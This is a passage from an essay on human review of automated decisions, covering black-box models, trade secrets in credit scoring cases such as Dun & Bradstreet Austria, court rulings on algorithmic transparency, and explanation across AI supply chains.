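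Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if an organisation had enough staff to review decisions so thoroughly that they could justify each one as their own, it would not need automation. This is a strong objection to promising that a person will examine every decision, but a much weaker one to review on request. Suppose a bank refuses a thousand people a month, thirty of them ask for a review, and each review takes two hours. The reviews take 60 hours, whereas deciding all thousand cases afresh would take 2,000. A smaller caseload would not solve another problem Clyde raises, which is that companies give reviewers responsibility without power.

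A harder case for the view is one where the score is the only evidence. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a man whom the Detroit police arrested solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. A reviewer who put the match aside would have found no other evidence against him, and since the police need grounds for an arrest, that would have protected him.

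An empty file would have the opposite effect at a bank. If the reviewer of the refused loan ignores the credit score, the stability number and the risk estimate, she still has a payslip, a list of transactions and the lending policy. She can work out whether the applicant can afford the repayments, but without the credit score she has little evidence of whether he pays his debts. The bank has no duty to lend to a stranger, so a lack of evidence counts against him. Whether a fresh decision helps someone can therefore depend on which side has to prove its case.

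A defender would answer that the reviewer should look for other evidence. She could ask for rent receipts or a letter from a previous lender, and under the Dutch draft, reviewers should consider relevant data that the algorithm never processed. This is a good answer for loans, but it is less convincing where a system detects fraud by comparing millions of accounts and each account looks ordinary by itself. The reviewer would then have to clear everyone who complained or go back to trusting the score.

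Justifications can also be too easy to produce. Górski concedes that a large language model could write a "seemingly convincing" one from the facts of a case and the output of explanation software, and he is working on logical rules to support such texts. But if a bank can use a model to defend a refusal and an approval equally fluently, the text is poor evidence that anyone considered the case. Consistency is probably the best safeguard. A bank that cites irregular pay as its reason for refusing one freelancer should be able to show that it treats other freelancers the same way, which a reviewer can't check from a single file.

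### Do not use what nobody can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations create the reviewer's problem when they choose the model. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or its owner keeps it secret. In either case she objects to the usual remedy of building a second model to explain the first.

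Her main argument is that, as a matter of logic, any separate explanation simpler than the model must misdescribe it somewhere. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a reviewer cannot tell whether the case under review is one of them.

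Even an explanation that predicts a model's results well may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could reproduce the results fairly accurately by using race. The explanation given to a judge would then be that the first model predicted a defendant's rearrest because he is black, even though that model has no information about his race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, the commercial tool from the Wisconsin case, of depending on race. She prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

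An unreadable model also makes it hard to add facts that it left out. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine the two themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. The bank's reviewer would have the same problem if the applicant showed her a contract for a permanent job that starts next month. The risk should presumably fall, but the reviewer cannot say by how much, because she does not know whether the stability number already reflects the irregular pay that the job will end.

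Complicated models also give people more opportunities to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, some of which staff enter by hand from a survey. Rudin calculates that if they mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. A reviewer who can check three inputs in a few minutes is unlikely to check 130.

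1. Where a decision can seriously harm someone, a reviewer must be able to find errors in it and take account of facts that the model left out.
2. She cannot do this reliably if the model is secret or too complex to follow.
3. A separate explanation does not solve the problem, because it misdescribes the model in some cases and she cannot tell which.
4. For almost all such decisions, someone could build a readable model that is about as accurate.
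5. Organisations should therefore not use unreadable models for such decisions.

Without the claim about accuracy, the argument would show only that unreadable models have a drawback. Rudin says she has yet to encounter a high-stakes application that needs one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) allows an exception where a black box is "absolutely necessary", but doubts that this ever happens. It criticizes most users of machine learning for never trying to build a readable model. One of its examples is Google's decision, during the 2018 California wildfires, to replace the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

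Two courts have ruled partly in line with this position. In decision 2018-765 DC, the French Conseil constitutionnel, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, conditionally upheld a law that let public bodies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The body responsible must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and intelligibly how it handled their case. The Conseil concluded that public bodies may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

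The EU's Court of Justice made a similar point in 2022 in C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about screening air passengers' data. EU law required the authorities to use criteria set in advance, and the Court held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria without human intervention. As Górski notes, the Court also acknowledged that AI can make it impossible to trace the reasoning behind a result, and so deprive people of their right to an effective remedy in court under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

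Both rulings are narrower than Rudin's proposal. The French one applies only to public bodies, and only when an algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. Both also address systems that change their own rules, whereas the bank's models have used the same weights since training ended. But the courts worried that people would be unable to understand or challenge a decision, and a model with fixed weights can cause the same problem.

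The best objection to Rudin is that she is most confident in her claim about accuracy when the data are structured, such as a table of incomes and missed payments, while the bank's transaction descriptions are free text. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy, which falls short of making the whole model understandable to a person. If the bank stopped using transaction descriptions, it might refuse more people who run their accounts carefully but have no credit history. If it returned to loan officers, it would replace an opaque model with people whose judgement may be inconsistent or prejudiced.

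Rudin's own work on New York's electrical grid suggests an answer. Her team predicted failures from data that included free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate models it found used a small number of meaningful features. The bank could likewise replace the stability number with a count of the months in the past year in which a salary arrived. A language model could do the counting, because the reviewer could check the result against the bank statement. Lenders may also have legal reasons to make this change. According to Górski, the Consumer Credit Directive restricts credit assessments to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate, and a bank would find it hard to show that a number nobody can interpret meets those requirements.

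Suppliers have little reason to offer such models. Rudin observes that a company charging for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a short, published rule instead. She thinks only policy can solve this problem.

### Check the system, not the case

Green thinks the law requires too much of reviewers, whatever model they face. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for human involvement that is "meaningful". He found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can provide this oversight.

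1. A rule that allows an algorithm on condition that a human oversees it protects people only if the human can recognise its mistakes.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. Even a perfect reviewer could not justify a system that the organisation should never have adopted.
4. Such rules nevertheless make flawed systems look safe, and they shift the blame for harm from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.
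5. Public bodies should therefore have to show that a system, and any human oversight of it, works before they use it.

Green also gives a general reason to expect human review to work poorly. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do. The agency then asks the same staff to say when the algorithm is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

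Green finds a related contradiction in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on COMPAS. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that is never allowed to change a sentence serves no purpose.

The Detroit arrest illustrates how blame shifts. The police chief blamed the arrest on "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief and the suppliers had chosen to introduce the technology, which the chief admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but he had no say in whether the department used it.

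Green would replace reliance on reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be prohibited, however accurate the system. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps them.

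If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test the combination, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

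Other writers look for guarantees that cover every case at once. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and others, proposes a way for an organisation to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. Before deciding any cases, the organisation publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from the rule that does not disclose it but would no longer match if anyone altered it. After each decision, the organisation supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify, without seeing the rule, that the committed rule produced this result from this person's data. The refused applicant could then be sure that the bank had not made an exception of him, but he would not learn whether the rule was a good one, because a bad rule applied consistently would pass the same test.

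The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) against a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, under a standard that includes due process, privacy and equality. Green cites him with some sympathy, but still wants human judgement for decisions that involve ethics and context. Green also wants the source code and training data open to scrutiny, so he would probably not accept a cryptographic proof as a substitute.

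These proposals leave out the individual. Even if the bank's model is well calibrated, meaning that its estimates of risk match how often people default, 69 of every hundred applicants with a score of 0.31 would repay, and the bank refuses all of them. A test of the whole system can't show whether the applicant is one of the 69. A low overall error rate also wouldn't have helped Jason, the man in the Dutch survey whose income the housing software miscalculated. Correcting that mistake requires no skill at prediction, so Green's doubts about people who second-guess forecasts hardly apply.

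Green can accept most of this, because he would keep human review. He wants organisations to stop citing it as the reason a doubtful system is safe. A procedure for correcting wrong incomes might easily pass the tests he proposes, though he points out that a review on request comes only after the harm. On his account, review would remain as a way to handle complaints but would no longer make an algorithm acceptable. It is less clear how this would work for the bank, because he designed the proposal for public bodies. A private lender has no city council to persuade, so a regulator would presumably have to take the council's place.

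### Six questions that divide the views

An organisation could follow much of this advice at once. A bank, for example, could choose a readable model, test it on thousands of past applications, give every applicant a counterfactual explanation and let a reviewer decide complaints from scratch. The views conflict when an organisation cannot or will not do all of this and must choose what to leave out. That choice depends largely on six questions, and each view relies on particular answers to them.

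| Question | Reasons are enough | Decide afresh | Do not use what nobody can read | Check the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do trade secrets keep the reviewer out? | No, because the organisation can disclose what would have changed the result and keep the formula secret | It matters little if the file holds other evidence | Yes, which is a reason to reject secret models | They may, but those who test the system must get the access or proof they need |
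| Can an organisation explain a model or data it bought? | Yes, at least by running it again with different inputs | It need not, if it can justify the outcome without them | Often not, and then it should not use them | Only if the supplier provides enough to test them before use |
| Can an explanation be checked by the person who receives it? | Yes, or at least by the reviewer | The justification can, and the model's explanation is beside the point | Not if a separate method produced it | Not reliably, so experts must test the system |
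| Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes? | Yes, once they know what the result depended on | Yes, if they can really ignore the score | Yes, but only with a readable model | Too rarely to make a flawed system safe |
| Do opaque models decide better than readable ones? | Either answer is compatible with the view | Not by so much that ignoring the score does more harm than good | No, or too little to justify the loss of readability | It varies, so each system needs its own test |
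| What can an audit find that a single review cannot? | Bias across groups, but a review can still settle the individual case | Inconsistent treatment, but not whether one outcome is justified | Many faults, but not enough to make an unreadable model acceptable | Most of the faults that matter |

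## Do trade secrets keep the reviewer out?

Courts have rarely let a trade secret settle a dispute about an automated decision. Some have ordered the owner to disclose the secret in confidence, and others have ruled against the decision because nobody could examine how the software reached it. But the material nearly always goes to a judge, an official or an expert, and the reviewer at the bank or phone company usually learns nothing from it.

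### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract, at EUR 10 a month, with a customer identified in court papers as CK. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the operator relied on an automated assessment that she was not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode.

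CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, as Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about CK "equal weighting", but this did not enable her to understand how it had arrived at her score.

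According to the agency's disclosure, CK's credit standing was very good, yet the operator had rejected her for poor credit. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna administrative court that later took up the case, thought it highly probable that the agency's information was false. A false explanation can be worse than none because it leads the person to contest the wrong thing.

CK now had a final judgment in her favour, but the agency sent her nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such judgments, to compel the agency to comply. The city refused, saying the agency had already done enough. The Vienna court considered that the city had no power to decide that, since its task was to enforce the judgment, not to reconsider it.

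The Vienna court therefore had to specify what the agency owed CK, precisely enough to back the order with a daily penalty. It appointed a university professor as its expert, and he proposed a minimum disclosure:

- the personal data about CK that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the agency had given CK for each factor
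- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

Suppose the agency gave four points to everyone aged 25 to 34 and six to those aged 35 to 44. CK would learn that she got four points for her age and would get six at 35. With all the values and the formula, she could redo the calculation. If the result did not match the score behind the refusal, she would know the explanation was wrong.

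Even a correct calculation would not prove that the agency had used this formula, because someone could write a formula afterwards to fit a single result. The expert therefore also wanted a list of at least 100 people whom the agency had scored by the same method in the six months before and after CK's score. The agency would document each case in the same way, or ask the court to pick a smaller set of at least 25. It would have to explain every score that the formula did not reproduce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the computer systems that had calculated the scores.

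This plan would have revealed the agency's method and data about a hundred other people. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of the plan EU law required.

### Neither a formula nor a refusal

The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The organisation must explain concisely, and in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. It must do so even if the calculation is complex.

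Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough for the agency to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier.

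The words "actually applied" matter in a case with two contradictory scores. If the Vienna court confirms the contradiction, the agency must explain how it arrived at both the bad result and the good one, and CK can ask to see the profile that the operator received. But a short explanation is hard to verify. If the agency told CK that she would have passed with an address in another district, she could not test this without the formula or the comparison cases. The Court mainly pointed her to a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct. She could use that right to find a wrong address, but not to check whether the agency had correctly explained how the address affected her score.

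The Court also held that an organisation which believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the competent court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a business secret, because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. It said much less about how to balance them. Any restriction must be proportionate, and the person must receive some information.

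### What happened next in Austria

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court (see its press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). So the Vienna court still had to decide what the agency must do for CK. It does not appear to have published a decision since, almost seven years after the judgment in her favour.

Within two weeks, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that each explanation had to address the individual's case. An agency that relied on a trade secret might have to give the material to the authority, and one that failed to inform people or to cooperate risked a fine. The old Austrian provision has not been repealed, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen,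 but authorities and courts are no longer allowed to apply it.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the federal court that had ruled for CK in 2019, had paused another complaint about a credit agency, dating from December 2018, to wait for the answer from Luxembourg. It decided that case in May 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency had denied making automated decisions and had claimed that no specific scores for the complainant existed. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies scores in 2016 and 2018 indicating "very good creditworthiness". The agency also invoked trade secrecy but never submitted the secret material, despite the court's repeated requests. The court rejected the secrecy claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

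Under the Luxembourg ruling, a company that wants to rely on a trade secret now has to show it to somebody, and it can lose the protection it asked for if it refuses. This may be the ruling's most useful effect.

The Datenschutzbehörde went further in a September 2025 decision against the credit agency KSV1870, which the privacy organisation noyb (2025) published. The authority found that the agency's automatic calculation and transmission of a risk score had itself breached the ban on solely automated decisions. It also ordered the agency to disclose the data and statistical principles behind the score and the importance of its inputs.

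Austria's highest administrative court has since narrowed the group of people who can ask for an explanation, so a request can fail before anyone considers whether the formula is a secret. In a case that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) decided in June, a man wanted a credit agency to explain a score that a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company could use such scores to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice, but the lower court had not established that it had refused him anything. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the ruling in his favour because the right to an explanation requires an actual automated decision, not just the possibility of one.

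On the same day, the court decided that general economic statistics do not become a person's own data just because an agency used them to calculate his score. The man in that case had argued otherwise because the agency had linked them to his age and place of residence. PPC Land reports in *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) that the judges left open whether an explanation of the decision must include such figures. The answer could matter a great deal to the applicant who was refused a loan, because if his credit score reflected the default rate in his district, the ordinary right to see his data would not get him that rate.

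### How courts elsewhere have responded

Courts in the United States, England, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain have dealt with similar refusals to disclose. Most of these disputes concern public bodies, and they range from a murder charge to an electricity discount.

| Case | Who asked | What they could not see | What the court did | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | Eric Loomis, a defendant whose sentencing file contained a COMPAS score | How the tool weighs its inputs | Upheld the sentence and required warnings with such scores | Neither Loomis nor the judges |
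| *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD*, federal court in Texas, 2017 | Teachers who could lose their jobs over scores from a supplier's software | The supplier's equations and source code | Let the teachers' due process claim proceed and left the secrets alone | The teachers' expert, in part |
| *Bridges*, England, 2020 | Ed Bridges, a campaigner who challenged police use of live facial recognition | Which faces the supplier had used to train the software | Declared the police's use of it unlawful | Nobody outside the supplier, as far as the judgment shows |
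| *State v. Pickett*, New Jersey, 2021 | Corey Pickett, a murder defendant | The source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples | Ordered access under a protective order | The order admitted the defence's experts |
| Uber and Ola, Amsterdam appeal court, 2023 | Drivers | Why the companies had blocked accounts, and how they scored drivers and allocated work | Ordered explanations | The drivers were to get explanations, not code |
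| Consiglio di Stato 8472/2019, Italy | Teachers whom software had assigned to distant provinces | How the software had allocated the posts | Ruled for the teachers | The ruling did not depend on anyone seeing it |
| BOSCO, Spanish Supreme Court, 2025 | Civio, a transparency foundation | The source code of a program that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount | Ordered the government to release it | Civio won the right to see it |

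The Wisconsin court was the most willing to accept secrecy. It reasoned that Loomis could check the inputs because they came from his own answers and his public criminal record. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had even refused the supplier's request to file a brief.

Checking the inputs is less useful than the Wisconsin judges assumed. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes how a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS rated him a high risk. He discovered that someone had answered one of the questions about him wrongly, but because the weights were secret, he could not show how much the error had raised his score. A loan officer who found a mistake in the inputs to a purchased credit score would have the same difficulty.

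In Houston, the school district understood its teachers' scores no better than the teachers did. It bought the scores, which were supposed to measure how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and did not verify them. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could but still failed to reproduce the scores. The district also explained that it could not correct one teacher's score alone, because a change might alter everyone else's, so even a sympathetic reviewer there could not have fixed a wrong score.

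The Houston judge thought he could protect both the teachers and the supplier. If a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Bridges*. South Wales Police had never established whether its facial recognition software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the supplier kept the composition of the training data confidential. The court found the supplier's desire for confidentiality understandable, but held that it did not release the police from their own duty to find out. The police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted. The court did not accept this check as a substitute for meeting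 that duty, partly because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

The Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, was the strictest with suppliers. It held that companies supplying software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. Nobody could understand how the software had assigned the teachers' posts, and the court found the procedure defective on that ground alone. The Spanish ruling is less useful against suppliers, because the state owned the BOSCO software and defended its secrecy on grounds of intellectual property and security.

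The Dutch rulings come closest to a private bank's position. The appeal court held that Uber and Ola could explain the main factors in their decisions without revealing their algorithms, and that they had not shown why secrecy should outweigh the drivers' interests. It also found that Uber had not proved that its staff played more than a symbolic role in some deactivations. A judge later ordered Uber to pay EUR 584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, which suggests that drivers can win the right to an explanation and still not receive one.

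Courts can order school districts or police forces to stop using a tool they cannot account for, because public bodies owe people duties that private companies mostly do not. Someone a bank has turned down therefore depends more on data protection law and on the courts' willingness to scrutinize claims of secrecy.

### How someone can inspect a secret

A protective order lets the other side in a lawsuit see secret material under conditions. In a typical American case, the side seeking access asks for specific material and explains why it matters. The owner objects and describes the harm disclosure could do. The judge decides who may see the material, where, and for what purpose, and can punish anyone who breaks the conditions. The experts file their report, and the court removes secret passages from the public version.

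In *Pickett*, the New Jersey court considered whether the defence had a rational basis for its request, how specific the request was, and how the court could protect the company's property. The company had offered access on its own terms, including a million dollars in liability if the code leaked. The court instead ordered the company to give access under a judge's supervision. It noted that outsiders had found faults in other DNA programs once they could read the code.

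The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly lets a judge restrict documents and hearings to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each party as well as their lawyers. If this rule applied to CK, she could insist that the court admit someone on her side other than her lawyer. But the rule was written mainly for disputes over stolen or misused secrets, and the Court of Justice based its answer in CK's case on other case law.

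In camera inspection keeps the other party out. The owner gives the material and its reasons for secrecy to a judge or authority, who decides whether the material is a trade secret, whether the explanation matches it, and how much to pass on. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires organisations that claim secrecy to make such a submission. Data protection authorities are well placed to receive this material because the GDPR binds their staff to professional secrecy and lets the authorities demand any information they need from an organisation and the companies that process data for it.

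Under this procedure, the judge hears about the formula from only one side. CK might notice at once that the agency had used an address she left years ago, but a judge would see nothing odd about it. CK's separate right to see her personal data, which the Court of Justice recognised, partly corrects this weakness, if the agency really gives her all of the data.

If a judge can't follow the material, a court-appointed expert can help. The court sets the questions, the expert examines the system and recalculates the score, and the parties receive the conclusions. The expert could tell CK that the agency's explanation matched its calculation without revealing the formula. Cryptographic proofs might one day allow part of this checking to be done without an inspector. But neither method can settle whether someone's address is an acceptable reason to refuse her a phone contract.

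Under Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, a person can ask for a review of a solely automated decision and for clear information about its criteria and procedures. The organisation may withhold commercial and industrial secrets, but if it does, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

The rule gives organisations a reason to hesitate before they invoke secrecy, but the authority does not have to audit. When it does, it looks for discrimination, so it could pass a system that had recorded one applicant's income wrongly. The law also no longer requires a human reviewer. An amendment in 2019 removed that requirement, and the president vetoed an attempt to restore it. A machine could therefore reconsider a Brazilian applicant's refusal.

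### Copying, gaming and Wexler's objection

A supplier's fear of copying is reasonable. A credit agency may spend years finding out which data predict default, and a competitor who knew the formula could use it immediately. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection once the information is generally known, so a single leak can destroy its value. The Vienna expert's plan included complete tables of how the agency converts data into points. With those tables and the formula, a rival could have scored anybody by the same method.

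A counterfactual for one customer reveals far less. If CK learned that she would have passed with two more points for her address, a competitor could do little with that. But a thousand such answers might let someone reconstruct much of a simple formula, so an agency that gives everyone an explanation takes some risk.

How easily people could game a disclosed algorithm depends on its inputs. CK cannot change her date of birth to get a better score from a credit agency, and few people would move house to get a phone contract. The argument for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection. If Uber published exactly how many minutes of detour make a trip suspicious, a dishonest driver could stay just below the limit. Uber therefore has a reason to withhold thresholds from drivers, but it can still tell a driver which trip it objected to.

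Neither fear justifies keeping a secret from everyone. Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) makes this argument about criminal trials and opposes a trade-secret privilege, which lets an owner withhold relevant evidence from a court case. In 2015 a California appeal court applied such a privilege to keep TrueAllele's source code from Martell Chubbs, a murder defendant.

Wexler's main objection is that protective orders already guard against the harm trade secret law is meant to prevent, competitors exploiting the information. A trade secret privilege mainly adds the power to keep evidence from the accused. Courts regularly require rival companies that sue each other to exchange secrets under protective orders. It would be strange to trust a rival's experts with source code but not the experts of a defendant who faces prison and has no use for the code outside the trial.

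She also expects owners to claim the privilege too often, since it could hide faults as well as inventions. The defendant would struggle to object, because he would have to show that the code matters to his defence, and he may be unable to do that before seeing it.

A supplier can object that people break court orders, and that an expert who has read its code cannot forget it if a competitor later hires her. Small suppliers might also leave the market if they faced a demand for their code at every trial. But a supplier that chooses to sell evidence for murder trials should expect the defence to test it. These objections are better arguments for strict conditions, such as reading the code in a locked room and a ban on working for competitors, than for a privilege to withhold the code.

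Wexler's argument is harder to apply to a phone contract. CK did not face prison, and a full inspection of the agency's systems would cost far more than the contract was worth. If every refused customer could demand one, other customers would end up paying for it. It makes more sense for an authority to inspect the formula once, check that the agency's standard explanations match it, and use the result for everyone the agency scores. Someone like CK, who has evidence that her own explanation is false, should still be able to get a closer inspection.

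### The reviewer is still waiting

None of this would have helped an employee of the phone operator who wanted to reconsider the decision to refuse CK a contract in the week it was made. The employee would have had a score and the name of the agency. The right to an explanation belonged to CK, and the litigation was between CK, the agency and the authorities. The operator was not a party, although it could have offered CK the contract at any time.

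The delay makes this worse. An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request for review under the GDPR, but the other Austrian complaint took more than six years to produce an order. A judge who eventually reads the formula may find that the person was right, but by then a phone customer will have bought from another company, or a borrower will have lost the house to another buyer.

The applicant can sometimes give the reviewer the information. Suppose the man who was refused a loan asks the credit agency for an explanation and learns that a missed payment in 2023 lowered his score. If he has a receipt for that payment, he can show it to the bank's reviewer, who can act on it without seeing the agency's formula. But this relies on the least powerful person involved to obtain the information, and it works only if the agency answers before the bank closes the review. He may also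 have to argue about whether the bank or the agency made the automated decision, a question the Court of Justice addressed in SCHUFA.

Trade secret law does not prevent a supplier from informing the reviewer directly. A secret shared in confidence can remain a secret, and companies routinely share secrets under confidentiality agreements. A credit agency could show the bank's reviewer the main factors behind each score, or let her ask a named specialist in confidence. The agency may have a commercial reason not to, since a bank that understood the score might build its own and stop paying. The bank could respond by refusing to buy scores that come without explanations.

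*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns what the person being scored may know. It does not decide whether a review under Article 22(3) counts as human intervention when the reviewer must accept a secret score on trust. If a court ruled that such a review does not count, a bank would have to obtain the reasons from its supplier, find other evidence or stop relying on the score.

An experiment could show how much the secrecy hinders reviewers. Researchers could plant known errors in a set of loan files, give half of the reviewers the supplier's confidential reasons for each score, and compare how many errors each group corrects. If both groups did equally badly, more disclosure to reviewers would be a poor remedy, and a lack of time, training or authority would be a more likely obstacle. If the informed group did much better, suppliers would need to justify the secrecy by showing that confidential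 access causes real harm, for example with records of leaks from reviewers or from experts under protective orders.

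## Can an organisation explain a model or data it bought?

An organisation can usually explain how it used a score it bought, but often not how the supplier produced it. Trade secrecy is only part of the reason. Each company in a chain of suppliers passes on a result without most of what it knows about where the result came from, and some companies know little about that themselves.

### One rejection, five companies

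In an invented case, a hotel chain rejects a woman who applied to manage one of its restaurants. The chain's screening software, which it bought from a vendor, rated her 2 out of 5 and labelled her "low commitment". The software uses a pre-trained language model to process each CV, along with a "reliability" score that the vendor buys from a scoring company. The scoring company calculated her score from job histories supplied by a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. The broker had mixed up her record with that of a namesake who left three jobs in one year.

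| Company | What it knows | What it passes on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data broker | Where it obtained each record | Names, employers and dates | The source, and how sure it was that two records belonged to one person |
| Scoring company | The records and its own formula | A reliability score of 38 out of 100 | The short jobs behind the score, and what exactly the formula predicts |
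| Maker of the language model | At best, what text it used for training and what it changed in each version | Use of the model and some general documentation | Most details of the training text, and the reasons for each change |
| Software vendor | Its instructions to the language model, and how it combines the results | A rating of 2 and the label "low commitment" | Which input led to the label, and which version of the model read the CV |
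| Hotel chain | Her application and its own cut-off | A rejection | The rating, the label and the names of the suppliers |

If she asks for a review, the hotel's reviewer can see from her CV that she spent eleven years with two employers, and might well ignore the label. But the reviewer would need answers from four other companies to explain the label, and the hotel has a contract with only one of them.

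The meaning of the reliability score may also have changed as it passed between companies. Suppose the scoring company designed it to predict whether call-centre staff would stay for six months, but the vendor treated it as a sign of general commitment. The reviewer sees only the vendor's label. Each company could describe its own step truthfully, even though nobody had tested whether the score predicts anything about restaurant managers.

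Running the application again may not help if the language model's maker has since updated it. The system prompts can also differ. These are standing instructions that companies often give a language model before it reads anyone's text. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in the chain can add its own prompts but cannot see the others'.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that research on accountability has focused too much on single organisations. A company may understand little about suppliers even one or two steps away. The chain can also vary from case to case, because the output of one service may determine which service receives the data next. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on one group of people, every product built on it has the same fault, and a customer who notices something odd may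 struggle to find out which supplier caused it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user of an AI system may not learn of a risk: suppliers keep what they know confidential, a supplier does not realise it has created the risk, or the risk arises only when several products are combined. Disclosure would help with the first but would do little for the hotel, because the broker doesn't know that it confused two people, and the reliability score became misleading only when the vendor used it for a new purpose.

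It is hard to say how many real decisions depend on chains this long. Cobbe and colleagues make a conceptual argument without counting cases, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

### Passing explanations along the chain

One solution would be for each company to explain its own step and for the hotel to combine the explanations. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), there are few or no standards for doing this across company boundaries. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studied how well this approach could work.

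Some explanations estimate how much a model's result changes when one input changes slightly. LIME, a common tool for this, makes many small changes to a case and fits a straight line to the results. When one model's result is an input to another, a company can combine the two explanations by multiplying the estimates. Suppose a scoring company estimates that an extra year in an applicant's last job adds 2 points to her reliability score, and a vendor that uses the score estimates that each point adds 0.03 to its own rating. The extra year then adds an estimated 0.06 to the vendor's rating.

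The errors also multiply. If the correct figures were 1.5 and 0.025, the extra year would add only 0.0375. The scoring company's estimate would be a third too high and the vendor's a fifth too high, so the combined estimate would be 60 per cent too high.

Hopkins and colleagues proved a general limit for a chain of *d* companies in a line. If *e* is the expected squared error in the explanation from the most distant supplier, the expected squared error in the combined explanation is at most

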